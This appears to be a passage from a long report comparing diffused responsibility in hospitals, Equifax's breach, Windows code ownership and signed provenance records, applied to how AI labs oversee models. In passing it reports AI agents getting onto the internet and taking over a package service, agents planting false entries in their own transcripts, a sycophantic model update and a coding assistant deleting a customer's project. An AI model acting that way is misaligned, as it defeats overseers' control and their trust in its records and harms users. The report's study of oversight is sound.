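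Jabin (2026) proposes in *Why digital health fails silently* that a fault often starts with a mismatch between a system's settings and the way people work. Automation and workarounds then hide it, shared software spreads it to many patients, and the clinician who finally notices the effects may have neither the information nor the authority to correct the cause. This general explanation describes the Houston screening fault well, and also much of what happened at OpenAI. But Jabin built it from earlier incident research and did not test it on new cases, so a good fit is to be expected.

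### How often unclear responsibility is to blame

The veterans' health system asks local teams to investigate serious delays and report the causes. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) analysed 88 such investigations from 2013 to 2018 in which computer systems played a part. The typical delay was six months. Unclear responsibility for follow-up contributed to 11 cases, including one in which a family doctor and a specialist both received biopsy results and neither took appropriate action.

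Other causes were more common. Too much information contributed to 20 cases and poor cover for absent staff to 18, while in 15 the system never generated a notification. One case could have several causes, and local teams may have labelled them differently. Even so, these figures are a reason not to blame every missed result on diffused responsibility. The failures of cover are a related problem, though. When biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave and scans went to a trainee who had moved on, one person was clearly responsible on paper but was not there.

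For *Fragmentation of Care Threatens Patient Safety in Peripheral Vascular Catheter Management* (2014), Castro-Sánchez, Charani and colleagues interviewed 39 staff at a London hospital group about the thin tubes that deliver drugs into a vein, which can cause infection if left in too long. One nurse called responsibility for the tubes "quite a grey area", in which doctors and nurses each pointed to the other. A doctor admitted to writing the insertion date on a sticker maybe twice, and assumed the nurses had an idea of how long the tubes had been in.

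The confusion arose even though the hospitals had a written policy for all of this. Some staff distrusted the evidence behind the policy, and others said the policy was hard to find. Following it could also cause resentment, because a nurse who removed a tube on schedule might leave a busy doctor to insert another. An AI engineer who stops a colleague's test run could cause similar resentment.

Intensive care was an exception. Staff there found the policy clear and said that doctors inserted the tubes and nurses looked after them. But Castro-Sánchez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses knew that the tubes were their responsibility and routines still failed because of poor documentation. Neither study measured infections, so it remains uncertain how much clear roles protect patients.

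The pattern extends beyond single hospitals. *Actions taken to safeguard the intended health care chain of older people* (Gustafsson, Zander and colleagues, 2022) reports on 169 troubling incidents described by 18 nurses in one Swedish city. In 52 of them, no one had the main responsibility for the patient, most often because too many people were involved. In only four, nurses could not reach information because it was in another computer system. The nurses chose which incidents to describe, but the difference suggests that access to records is sometimes the smaller problem.

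*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 of 25 doctors at one US children's hospital said it was uncertain who should handle results that arrived after a patient had left. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a systematic review, found similar confusion among clinicians, other staff and patients.

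*Communicating abnormal cervical cancer screening results* describes a counterexample from Norway, where family doctors felt that sharing responsibility with the laboratory made patients safer. The laboratory sent each result with a recommendation for what to do next, so the doctor did not have to look up the guideline. The two shared the work, but each had a different part of it. This was the doctors' impression, not a measured reduction in missed results, but it fits the idea that overlapping duties cause more trouble than divided ones.

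### Where hospitals differ from AI labs

Hospital evidence is most useful to an AI lab for understanding how people respond to alerts, and the comparison is more limited on other questions. Doctors and engineers both receive more messages than they can study, and both can assume that a colleague will act.

A positive screening test usually has a known next step, but a warning at an AI lab often does not, because the same network scan may be an expected part of a hacking test or the start of a real attack. AI labs may therefore miss warnings through misjudgement more often than hospitals do. Even with a rule about who must respond, that person would still have to work out what the warning means.

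Another difference is that the Houston clinicians could open the patient's record and read the full report. A phone call to a lab engineer who cannot open the logs or the weights would achieve less than a call to one of those clinicians.

Hospital patients provide an extra safeguard because they know that the test took place and can ask for the result. The people whom an AI system might harm usually don't know that a lab has received a warning. Hugging Face, for example, could not have asked OpenAI about an alert from a test it had never heard of.

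Labs have an advantage over hospitals because their software can pause a test run when nobody replies, whereas hospital software cannot perform a colonoscopy. A mistaken pause wastes computing time and causes some irritation. But labs have much less time to respond. The Houston researchers allowed clinicians four weeks, while OpenAI's agents were on the internet within about a day of the restart on 7 July.

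## Named doctors and structured handovers as remedies in healthcare

If two doctors can each leave a test result to the other, a possible remedy is to make one of them responsible. England tried something similar in April 2014, when it required general practices to give every patient aged 75 or over a named, accountable general practitioner (family doctor). Two large studies found that patients were no more likely to keep seeing the same doctor afterwards. Hospitals have had more success with I-PASS, a method for handing over patients at the end of a shift, although the evidence that it improves handovers is stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm.

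### England's named doctors

Until 2004, English patients registered with an individual doctor. They now register with a practice and may see a different GP there at each visit. NHS England's *2014/15 GMS Contract Negotiations* (2013), a letter to the health service's regional managers, promised every older patient one GP with overall responsibility for their care. This was meant to keep older people healthier and out of hospital.

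The UK Government's 2014 regulations on general practice contracts required the accountable GP to take the lead in ensuring that the patient received the services they needed from the practice, respond in good time to their physical and psychological needs, see that they got a health check if they asked for one, and work with other health and social care staff. The practice had to tell each patient the GP's name and explain the role.

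Doctors' representatives expected these duties to change little. In Pulse's *Q&A: Named GP scheme for the over-75s*, a negotiator for the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, wrote that the scheme should not create a huge amount of extra work, because many practices already listed a "usual doctor" for each patient. The BMA's *The named GPs' responsibilities* describes the position as "largely a role of oversight". Patients can still see any GP in the practice, and the named GP does not have to change their working hours.

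### Older patients compared with younger ones

Tammes, Payne and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care*, took a random sample of 27,500 patients from 139 practices and compared the two years before April 2014 with the two years after. The scheme applied to the whole country at once, which left no untreated group of the same age, so the researchers compared 9,682 patients who were 75 or over throughout with 12,115 who stayed under 75. They excluded patients who turned 75 during the study. If the scheme worked, continuity of care should have improved in the older group relative to the younger one.

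They scored continuity of care, meaning how consistently a patient sees the same doctor, from 0 to 1. The score is the chance that two of a patient's consultations, picked at random, were with the same GP. For example, a patient who sees one GP three times and another twice has ten possible pairs of consultations, four of which are with the same GP, so the score is 0.4.

| Outcome | 75 and over, before | 75 and over, after | Under 75, before | Under 75, after |
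|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average continuity score | 0.434 | 0.403 | 0.422 | 0.397 |
| At least one emergency admission | 19.9% | 26.2% | about 11.6% | about 13.6% |

Continuity fell by nearly the same amount in both groups. After adjustment for illness, deprivation and other factors, the older group's score fell by 0.005 more, a difference that could be due to chance. Emergency admissions rose in both groups, but the odds of an admission rose 19% more among the older patients (95% confidence interval 7% to 33%).

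The larger rise does not show that the scheme harmed anyone. Everyone in the study was two years older in the second period, and two years of ageing usually affects an 82-year-old's health more than a 68-year-old's. Admissions in the two groups would probably have diverged even without the new rule. Tammes and colleagues also point out that continuity fell equally in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference in admissions.

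The choice of patients made this problem worse. The sample included only people who were still alive in 2016, which the researchers acknowledge may have made it unusually healthy. This probably also affected the trend, because everyone had at least two years left to live when the first period ended, but some may have been in their last months during the second. People often need hospital care near the end of life, so such a sample would tend to show rising admissions even if nothing else had changed, with a steeper rise among older patients. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit.

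Other changes complicated the comparison. The 2014 contract also introduced a separate scheme for patients at high risk of emergency admission, with care plans and same-day telephone consultations. From April 2015 younger patients began to get named GPs under an extension that NHS England (2014) had announced the previous autumn. Their GPs had a lighter role, but the comparison group was now partly treated in the second year.

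### A sharper comparison at age 75

Barker, Lloyd and Steventon (2016), in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, largely avoided the problem of ageing by using regression discontinuity, a method that tests for a sudden jump at the age where a rule begins to apply. The Health Foundation, the charity whose analysts worked on the study, explains that people's health needs do not usually change suddenly on a birthday. A jump in care at 75 would therefore probably be due to the scheme.

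The study covered 255,469 patients at 200 practices. At age 75, the share with a named GP jumped from 3.5% to 79.8%. Since some patients did not follow the rule, the researchers divided any jump in the outcome by the jump in the share with a named GP. They measured continuity as the proportion of a patient's GP contacts that were with the doctor they saw most often. If that proportion had jumped by 0.038, the estimated effect of having a named GP would have been 0.038 divided by 0.763, or 0.05.

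Naming a GP had an estimated effect of 0.00 on the share of contacts that were with the patient's usual doctor (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.02). At best, about two more contacts in every hundred were with that doctor. The number of GP contacts and referrals did not change significantly either. The study plan, which Lloyd and Steventon (2016) published as *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care*, excluded patients in the separate high-risk scheme, so this is a fairly clean test of naming a doctor and telling the patient.

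A Department of Health spokesperson told Pulse that nine months was too short for the benefits to appear. That was a reasonable objection in 2016, but Tammes and colleagues later followed patients for two years and still found no improvement in continuity. Barker and colleagues did not study hospital admissions, so the evidence on admissions is weaker. Neither study measured whether patients felt reassured or found it easier to get an explanation when something went wrong, and a name on a letter could help with both.

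### What the named doctor lacked

The scheme did not reserve any of the named doctor's time, so a practice could spend the money it received sensibly without giving any named GP more time with their patients. Wise (2016), in *Having a named accountable GP does not improve continuity of care*, reports that practices' core funding rose from £66 to £74 per patient per year when the duty came in, though NHS England was also moving money into core funding from payments for meeting clinical targets. According to CCG Alert (2014), local budget holders also had to find at least £5 per patient to support GPs' plans for older people and others with complex needs.

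Being named also gave doctors no control over appointments. A patient who called with a bad chest might get whichever GP was free, who was less likely to be the named doctor if that doctor worked part-time. The Health Foundation suggests changing how receptionists work or organising large practices into small teams whose doctors cover for one another, either of which would affect who sees the patient.

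The flow of information hardly changed either. The regulations required practices to tell patients who their named doctor was, but not to notify that doctor when something happened to a patient. Reports from night and weekend services had to be reviewed promptly, but any "clinician within the practice" could review them. News of an 80-year-old's emergency on Saturday night could therefore reach the practice on Monday without reaching the GP accountable for that patient.

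Tammes and colleagues note that most practices already had a GP's name against each patient on their computers, often with little significance for the patient's care. The main change was that patients now learned the name. Some practices allocated patients automatically, and the named GP was not necessarily the one a patient saw most.

Local health service managers could check a code in each patient's record to see whether the practice had told the patient who their named doctor was. Management in Practice reported that a practice that failed to comply risked a breach-of-contract notice, and suggested that the role had "greater political than clinical importance". In Bovens's terms, the practice had to answer to a forum for assigning a doctor, but the scheme created no forum in which the named doctor had to explain a patient's poor care. By contrast, a named executive at a British bank can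 face a personal fine.

These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them separately. The studies do not show which of time, information or control over appointments would have made the most difference, or whether individual GPs felt more accountable. English policy has since moved towards focusing on the patients who most need to see the same doctor. NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27* requires groups of practices to identify and prioritise these patients.

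### How I-PASS works

I-PASS deals with a shorter and more frequent transfer of responsibility. When a hospital doctor goes home, a colleague takes over patients whom they may never have met. The five parts of the name tell the doctors what to cover, both aloud and in writing:

| Part | What the doctors cover | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | This child could get worse tonight. |
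| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened and the current plan | She is six, has severe asthma and has needed oxygen since noon. |
| Action list | What the incoming doctor must do | Examine her again at 10 p.m. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do about it | If she needs more oxygen, call intensive care. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and can ask questions | The doctor restates the plan and asks how much more oxygen would be worrying. |

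The fourth part passes on the outgoing doctor's judgement as well as the facts, so a colleague who sees the oxygen level drop at 3 a.m. does not have to work out from scratch whether it matters. The fifth lets the outgoing doctor catch a misunderstanding before leaving, which an electronic alert cannot do.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a programme that included much more than the five-letter mnemonic. Residents (doctors in specialist training) attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and were given a computer course to study on their own. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback. Posters and a logo promoted the method, and seven of the nine hospitals built a template for it into their electronic records.

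### The effect on errors and harm

The study took place on children's wards in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, the researchers measured errors for six months, spent the next six months introducing the programme, and then measured errors again over the same six months a year later. Nurses searched patients' records, incident reports and staff surveys for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each one without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme was introduced.

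Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

Injuries that better care could not have prevented barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100. This is reassuring because that rate should also have fallen if the nurses had just searched less carefully the second time. But the study had no comparison hospitals, so something else that improved at the same time could account for part of the result. The nurses also knew which period they were in.

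The detailed figures give more reason for caution. Errors at one hospital fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall drop would have been about 17%. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero, and "other and multifactorial" errors fell from 239 to 106. Together, these two categories accounted for nearly half of the total fall in errors. The drop to zero could partly reflect a change in how people classified errors. Medication errors, the most common type, fell only slightly.

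Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, that surgeons in training were still writing better handovers 18 months after the programme, but that readmissions and the complications they examined had not changed significantly. A later small audit in Sudan, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, also reports improvement in every part of the handover.

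The strictest test was in six Argentine pediatric intensive care units, which adopted I-PASS in random order. Handovers improved, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The confidence interval ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so the trial could have missed a useful benefit. Intensive care staff already watch their patients closely, so there may be less harm for better handovers to prevent.

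### Nominal and effective assignment

An assignment is effective if the responsible person knows that the job is now theirs, receives the information they need, and has the time and authority to act on it. An assignment that only records who is responsible is nominal. The assignments of England's accountable GPs were mostly nominal. A lab's assignments would be too if it named an owner for each model but continued to send test results to other people, or did not let the owner stop a run.

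A hospital doctor starting a shift already has much of what makes an assignment of responsibility effective. They are on duty, they can treat the patient, and the previous doctor is leaving. I-PASS gives them better information and requires them to confirm that they have understood it. The results therefore provide some evidence about how to pass on information, but little about what happens when someone gains authority, because the programme gave the doctors no new powers.

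The two remedies are too different to compare directly. A GP may be responsible for an older patient for years, while a night shift lasts hours. I-PASS came with training, observation and feedback, any of which might explain its success, while the named-doctor scheme came mainly with a letter. The researchers also looked for different outcomes. A handover can prevent a mistake that same night, but keeping an 80-year-old out of hospital depends on much more than their GP.

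The English studies also had stronger designs, since both had comparison groups, while Starmer and colleagues compared hospitals only with their own past. There is good evidence that naming a doctor did little to improve continuity when the doctor's time, information and control over appointments stayed much the same. There is also good evidence that I-PASS improves what one doctor tells another, but weaker evidence that this reduces harm to patients.

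None of this shows that England's scheme would have worked if the named GPs had received more than a title. Researchers could test this by giving some named GPs reserved appointments and a notice whenever one of their patients went to hospital, then comparing their patients with those of GPs who had only the title.

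## Divided responsibility for software at Equifax and Microsoft

Equifax, one of the three largest credit bureaus in the United States, had staff whose job was to repair flaws in its software, but in March 2017 a warning about a serious flaw failed to reach those who needed it. Two months later, attackers used that flaw to start stealing personal information about some 148 million people, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Microsoft kept records of who had changed each of several thousand Windows components, so researchers could test whether components with scattered contributors failed more often.

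The two main accounts of the Equifax breach have different weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew on the company's documents and interviews with its officials. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) acknowledges that the auditors did not independently check Equifax's security controls. Republican staff in the House of Representatives wrote the other account. They reviewed more than 122,000 pages and interviewed three former employees, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

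Equifax complained that it had only a few hours to review the House report and had found "significant inaccuracies", according to Defense Daily's *House Panel Finds Massive Equifax Breach Entirely Preventable*. Democratic staff of the House Oversight and Science Committees were also unhappy, but mainly because the report left out the reforms they wanted. Their paper, *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018), calls the investigation bipartisan. The accounts agree on most of what happened.

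### The warning about Apache Struts

Apache Struts is free software for building web applications. Equifax used it, though it was developed outside the company, in the online portal where people dispute errors in their credit reports. When the makers of such software find a flaw, they can publish a corrected version, but they usually have no list of the companies still running the old one. Each company has to hear about the flaw, find every copy it uses and install the corrected version (the patch). Attackers can also learn what to look for from the announcement.

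A US government security team published a warning about Struts on 8 March. According to the House Oversight Committee, Equifax's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people the next day and told anyone running Struts to patch it within 48 hours. But the mailing list was out of date, and GAO found that it omitted the people who would have patched the portal.

Intruders scanned Equifax's systems on 10 March, found the portal and later confirmed that they could run commands on it, though they took no data. The theft began on 13 May, in what GAO calls a separate incident. Patching within 48 hours might have been too late to keep the first intruders out, but it would have fixed the vulnerability about two months before the theft began.

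About a week after the warning, Equifax scanned its network for vulnerable copies of Struts, but the scan missed the portal. The usual explanation is that the scanner checked only the website's top folder, while Struts was in a folder below it. GAO does not explain why the scan missed the portal.

The email and the scan both depended on knowing where Struts was, so they were not independent safeguards. Staff needed to know this to choose the right recipients for the email and to judge whether a clean scan was believable. A complete inventory of Equifax's software would have helped with both. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with the checkpoint it overlooked when it shut down its research model.

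### The expired certificate

Equifax also had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. Much of that traffic was encrypted, and the device could inspect it only with a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential that expires. The certificate expired and nobody replaced it. The device then let encrypted traffic through uninspected, so the attackers' commands and the stolen data passed unnoticed.

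The accounts disagree about how long the lapse lasted. GAO says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee says the whole lapse lasted 19 months. Either way, the monitoring had stopped long before the theft began. The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important parts of its business, so the lapse is unlikely to have been one employee's oversight.

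If the device had blocked traffic when its certificate expired, the portal would have stopped working and somebody would have complained. Instead, the device let the traffic through, which kept the portal running but hid the fault. This can be reasonable for a public service if the device also alerts someone that inspection has stopped. The Houston hospital's wrong setting went unnoticed for much the same reason.

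On 29 July an administrator making routine checks replaced the certificate and noticed signs of an intrusion. The attack had lasted about 76 days. Equifax took the portal offline on 30 July, and its security chief told the chief executive about the intrusion on 31 July.

By then the attackers had found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get into 48 unrelated databases, as well as the three that served the portal. Equifax had not separated the databases from one another or limited how often anyone could query them, and the attackers ran about 9,000 queries. A prompt patch would probably have stopped this attack, but the damage also depended on these other decisions.

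The attackers left the system logs intact, and Equifax used them to rebuild the attackers' queries and rerun them on a separate system. Even with good logs, Equifax first concluded that one query had returned nothing, when that query had exposed the data of about 2.5 million people.

### Two chiefs with different bosses

Before the breach, Equifax's chief information officer, who ran its technology, reported to the chief executive, while the chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer. The security side circulated warnings, but the technology side had to install the patches. If the two disagreed, or each thought the other was handling a problem, no one below the chief executive had authority over both.

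The House Oversight Committee, in a report quoted by Defense Daily, found that Equifax lacked "clear lines of authority" in managing technology and had an "execution gap" between making policy and carrying it out. The committee traced the division of responsibility to a disagreement between earlier holders of the two posts. Equifax kept the division after both had left, which is close to what Bovens meant by fatherless traditions.

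A security officer who reports to the head of technology may find it hard to criticise that person's systems, which is a good argument for keeping the two roles separate. But the separation did not give the security staff any power over the technology staff. They could order a patch to be installed within 48 hours but could not tell whether anyone had installed it.

After the breach, Equifax created the post of chief information security officer, who reports directly to the chief executive. This keeps security outside the technology department and brings its concerns to a more senior executive, but it does not by itself ensure that a mailing list is kept up to date. Equifax also told GAO that it was introducing a process to confirm that staff had dealt with known flaws, which is more directly related to the original problem. GAO did not assess whether either change worked.

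### Whether one employee had failed

Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as Equifax's chief executive, told Congress in October 2017 that the person responsible for passing on the warning had not done so, and he also blamed the scanner. The day before he testified, the company dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior vice-president in its technology department, for not forwarding the email.

Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) reports Payne's reply that a senior vice-president could not sensibly be expected to forward every such alert to people several levels below. The House Oversight Committee was sympathetic. Payne was one of more than 400 recipients of the alert, and nobody had told him to forward it.

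Smith's claim is partly true. If Payne had forwarded the email to the right person, that person might well have patched the portal. A manager who learns of a serious flaw in software his staff may be using also has some duty to ask whether they know about it.

However, the claim explains the breach poorly. Someone let the mailing list go out of date, someone misconfigured the scan, and someone failed to renew the certificate. Payne's email explains none of these failures. If Equifax had replaced him and changed nothing else, the next warning would have gone to the same outdated list. Blaming one person also had an obvious advantage for Equifax's leaders, as it did for xAI's when the company blamed a new employee for Grok's altered prompt.

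Under Thompson's approach to many hands, some people would still be responsible. Who they are would depend on who was supposed to maintain the list and the certificates, and on whether a competent executive should have expected such tasks to lapse. With hundreds of certificates expired, an executive probably should have expected it. GAO does not identify, even by role, the people who were supposed to maintain the list and the certificates.

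Outside pressure came mostly after the theft. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate and penalise Equifax, but had no authority to examine credit bureaus in advance for compliance with the main law it enforces. Three federal agencies that bought Equifax's identity checks made their own assessments and changed their contracts, and the tax authority ended one contract. The people whose records Equifax held had less leverage, because lenders had supplied much of the information.

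### What Microsoft measured in Windows Vista

The Equifax case cannot show how often divided responsibility leads to faults, since companies with equally confusing arrangements may never make the news. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined the question statistically, using 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) from Windows Vista with more than 50 million lines of code in total.

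For each component, they combined the record of every edit with Microsoft's staff hierarchy to calculate eight measures. They illustrate these with an invented company of 100 people:

| Measure | What it records | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Current employees who edited the component | 32 |
| Former engineers | People who edited it and then left the company | 0 |
| Edits | Number of times anyone changed its code | 250 |
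| Depth of ownership | How far down the hierarchy one person's team accounts for more than 75% of edits | Level 2 |
| Size of the owning team | That team as a share of the larger organisation it belongs to | 7 of 30 people |
| Main organisation's share of edits | How much of the work came from the owner's organisation | 200 of 250 edits |
| Owning team's share of engineers | How many of those who edited the component were in that team | 5 of 32 engineers |
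| Number of organisations | Organisations that each made more than 10% of edits | 2 |

In the example, one small team made 190 of the 250 edits, or 76%, so the component has an owner fairly low in the hierarchy. If the edits had come evenly from three departments, only the head of the company would have overseen at least 75% of them. Nagappan and colleagues expected such a component to fail more often, because nobody close to the code would have a full view of it.

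They then used logistic regression, which turns the eight measures into a probability that a component is failure-prone. They built the model on a random two-thirds of the components and tested it on the remaining 1,136, counting failures in the first six months after release. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits. On average, 87% of the components the model marked as failure-prone really were (precision), and it found 84% of all failure-prone components (recall).

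Models built from more familiar measures did worse:

| Information in the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependence on other components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Faults found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

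This result is impressive, but the winning model uses more than organisational structure. One of its eight measures is the number of edits, which also appears in the model of code changes, and another is the number of engineers. Nagappan and colleagues do not publish the weight of each measure, so it is unclear how much the hierarchy itself contributed. They also do not report what share of components counted as failure-prone. If half did, a model that marked every component as failure-prone would have had a precision of 50%, and the reported precision should be compared with that rather than with zero.

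Nagappan and colleagues also trained the model on some parts of Vista and tested it on others. A manager would want to know whether it could predict faults in the next version or at another company, and the researchers were careful not to assume that it could.

A less prominent finding is that a component inherited from an earlier Windows had 31 engineers on average, only two of whom had worked on that component for Windows Server 2003. Thirty-one people form 465 possible pairs (31 × 30 ÷ 2), far too many for everyone to keep everyone else informed. The newcomers' work could depend heavily on whether they knew which two colleagues to ask about the earlier work.

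### Components with many small contributors

*Don't Touch My Code!*, a 2011 paper by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, used simpler measures. It defined a component's ownership as the share of changes made by its most active contributor, and a minor contributor as someone who made less than 5% of the changes. For example, if six engineers made 120, 50, 21, 3, 3 and 3 of a component's 200 changes, its ownership is 60% and it has three minor contributors.

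In Windows Vista and Windows 7, these measures were related to faults found before release and failures after it. Components with more minor contributors tended to have more of both. When Bird and colleagues removed minor contributions from an existing method for predicting faults, its predictions became much worse.

They also found that engineers often made small changes to code they hardly knew because they mainly worked on another component that depended on it and needed something altered. This is an ordinary and sensible reason, and forbidding such changes would leave engineers waiting for a busy owner. Extra review of newcomers' changes would cause less delay.

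### Weaker results in other projects

Later studies confirm the general relationship at Microsoft but give less reason to rely on it elsewhere. In the 2015 study *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Microsoft researchers repeated the work on four of the company's products, using individual files and folders instead of large components, and again found that ownership was related to faults. The best measures identified faulty files with a median precision of 74% but a recall of only 38%, so they missed most faulty files. Recall was 60% for folders.

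The researchers studied smaller units because a manager can do little with the finding that a large component has no clear owner if assigning one would mean redesigning Windows.

*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Windows Vista with two open-source projects, the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse. It found a relationship between code ownership and software quality in all three, but the strength of the relationship varied with how each project organised its work.

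The most discouraging replication, *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* by Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, found only a weak relationship between ownership and faults in seven open-source Java projects. The best-performing ownership measure was significantly related to faults in fewer than half of the projects, and some measures were significant in none. One explanation is that a few "heroes" write most of the code in many open-source projects. If nearly every component has a dominant author, ownership differs too little between components to predict faults well.

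Seven projects is a small sample, and a small project may have too few faults for a modest effect to be detectable. Still, the finding weakens any claim that scattered contributions lead to faults everywhere.

Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, examined the lines of code that programmers later had to fix. Those lines were more often the work of one person than of several. Experience with the particular file also mattered more than general experience. This suggests that having many contributors is a warning sign partly because some of them are new to the code, and not because people working on the same lines interfere with one another.

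Measuring code ownership by authorship also leaves out reviewers. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) found that many developers in two open-source systems wrote nothing for a given component but reviewed changes to it. Components with a larger share of inexperienced reviewers were more likely to have faults after release, so a second approval is more useful when it comes from someone who knows the code.

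### Cause or symptom

Splitting software work among many people could cause faults. A newcomer may not know why an odd-looking line of code is there, and two teams may make changes that work separately but not together, as happened with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. If it is unclear who owns the code, there may also be nobody to decide whether a risky repair is worthwhile.

Faults could also cause the division of work, since a difficult component breaks often and each fault brings in another engineer to repair it. Important components also complicate the statistics, because many teams need to change them and many customers use them, which makes their faults more likely to be found. Either effect could produce a strong association between divided work and faults even if dividing the work did no harm.

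Nagappan and colleagues counted failures after release, so those failures cannot have attracted the engineers who worked on the component before release. But a difficult component could have both attracted more engineers and failed more often, so the timing only slightly strengthens the causal explanation. Bird and colleagues controlled for size, complexity and the amount of change, and still found that the number of minor contributors improved the prediction of failures. This makes the causal explanation more plausible, though a component can be difficult in ways those measures do not capture.

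*The Effect of Branching Strategies on Software Quality*, another Microsoft study, reports more failures after release where the branches in Windows did not match the organisation of the teams. Branches are separate copies of the code in which teams work before combining their changes. The finding fits the idea that poor coordination causes faults, but managers had not assigned the branches at random either. A better test would be to give some comparable components a clear owner, leave others as they were and count the later failures.

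A lab could test a grader or serving program more thoroughly when many occasional contributors have changed it, even if their number is only a symptom of difficult code and doesn't itself cause faults. Reorganising teams takes much more effort, and the evidence for it is weaker.

The Windows measures also define an owner as whoever did most of the work, rather than whoever has a duty to look after the result. Struts was written outside Equifax, so a count of edits by Equifax's own staff would have identified no owner for the company's copy. Somebody at Equifax still had to know the copy was there and replace it when the warning came. AI labs also rely on components made by others, including the package service that OpenAI's agents took over in 2026, and they have to appoint owners for these because the record of edits will not identify any. Even an owner who installs every update promptly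 would have no protection if someone had tampered with the update itself.

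## What signed records prove about the origin of software and models

Software companies use signed records to show where a program came from and whether anyone has altered it since. In 2025 some AI companies began signing models in the same way. Inside a lab, such records could connect artifacts that different teams hold, so an investigator could trace a bad output to the training run that produced the model. However, attackers have distributed malicious software with valid signatures, and a signature on a change does not show that anyone read the change.

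### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in a system prompt gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash.

A hash does not reveal what is in a large file, so a lab could give its incident responders the hash of every checkpoint without giving them access to the weights. Hashes of short texts are less safe to share, because anyone who guesses the exact text can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

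A digital signature links a file's hash to a signer. Software calculates the signature from the hash and a private key that the signer keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or that the key's owner was the one who signed it.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, makes stolen keys less useful. It issues short-lived keys tied to identities people already have and records the signatures in a log (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). The owner of an identity can search the log for signatures they did not make.

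### Attestations and the SLSA levels

A signature on a model's weights does not show how the lab produced them. For that, a lab needs an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact. A widely used format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps by which people make software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a statement three main parts:

- **Subject:** the hash of each artifact that the statement is about.
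- **Predicate type:** the kind of statement, such as a build record or the result of a security scan.
- **Predicate:** the details.

The details in a build record often follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security levels for producing software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these details as the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the input components. Signing the record binds the output to its inputs, the step that produced it and a signer.

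in-toto matches artifacts by hash alone. An engineer can rename a checkpoint or move it to another folder and its record still applies, but after even one weight changes, the file no longer matches any record.

Each statement still depends on the honesty and competence of its signer. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, words every claim about a model "as attested by identity A" in its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), and leaves recipients to decide whether they trust A. The SLSA build levels make it harder for A to be wrong or dishonest:

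| Level | What it adds | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the software was built | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service that writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | Separation between builds, and a signing key that the build's own steps cannot reach | Tampering during the build |

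SLSA's *Build* describes an L1 record as "trivial to bypass or forge" because a developer can write it by hand. At L2, the build service writes the record. L3 adds protection that would matter especially for AI training and testing, where the model itself may run code. OpenAI's agents planted false entries in some of their own transcripts in 2026, so a model should not be able to reach the system that signs the record of its training.

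### Tracing a deleted folder

Suppose again that the coding assistant has deleted a customer's only copy of a project. This time, the lab has kept six signed records, each containing the hash of the one before it. The shortened hashes in the table are invented.

| Record and its hash | Main contents | Points to | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, a41c | Hashes of the data files, their sources and the filters used | – | Had the model learned from examples of deleting files? |
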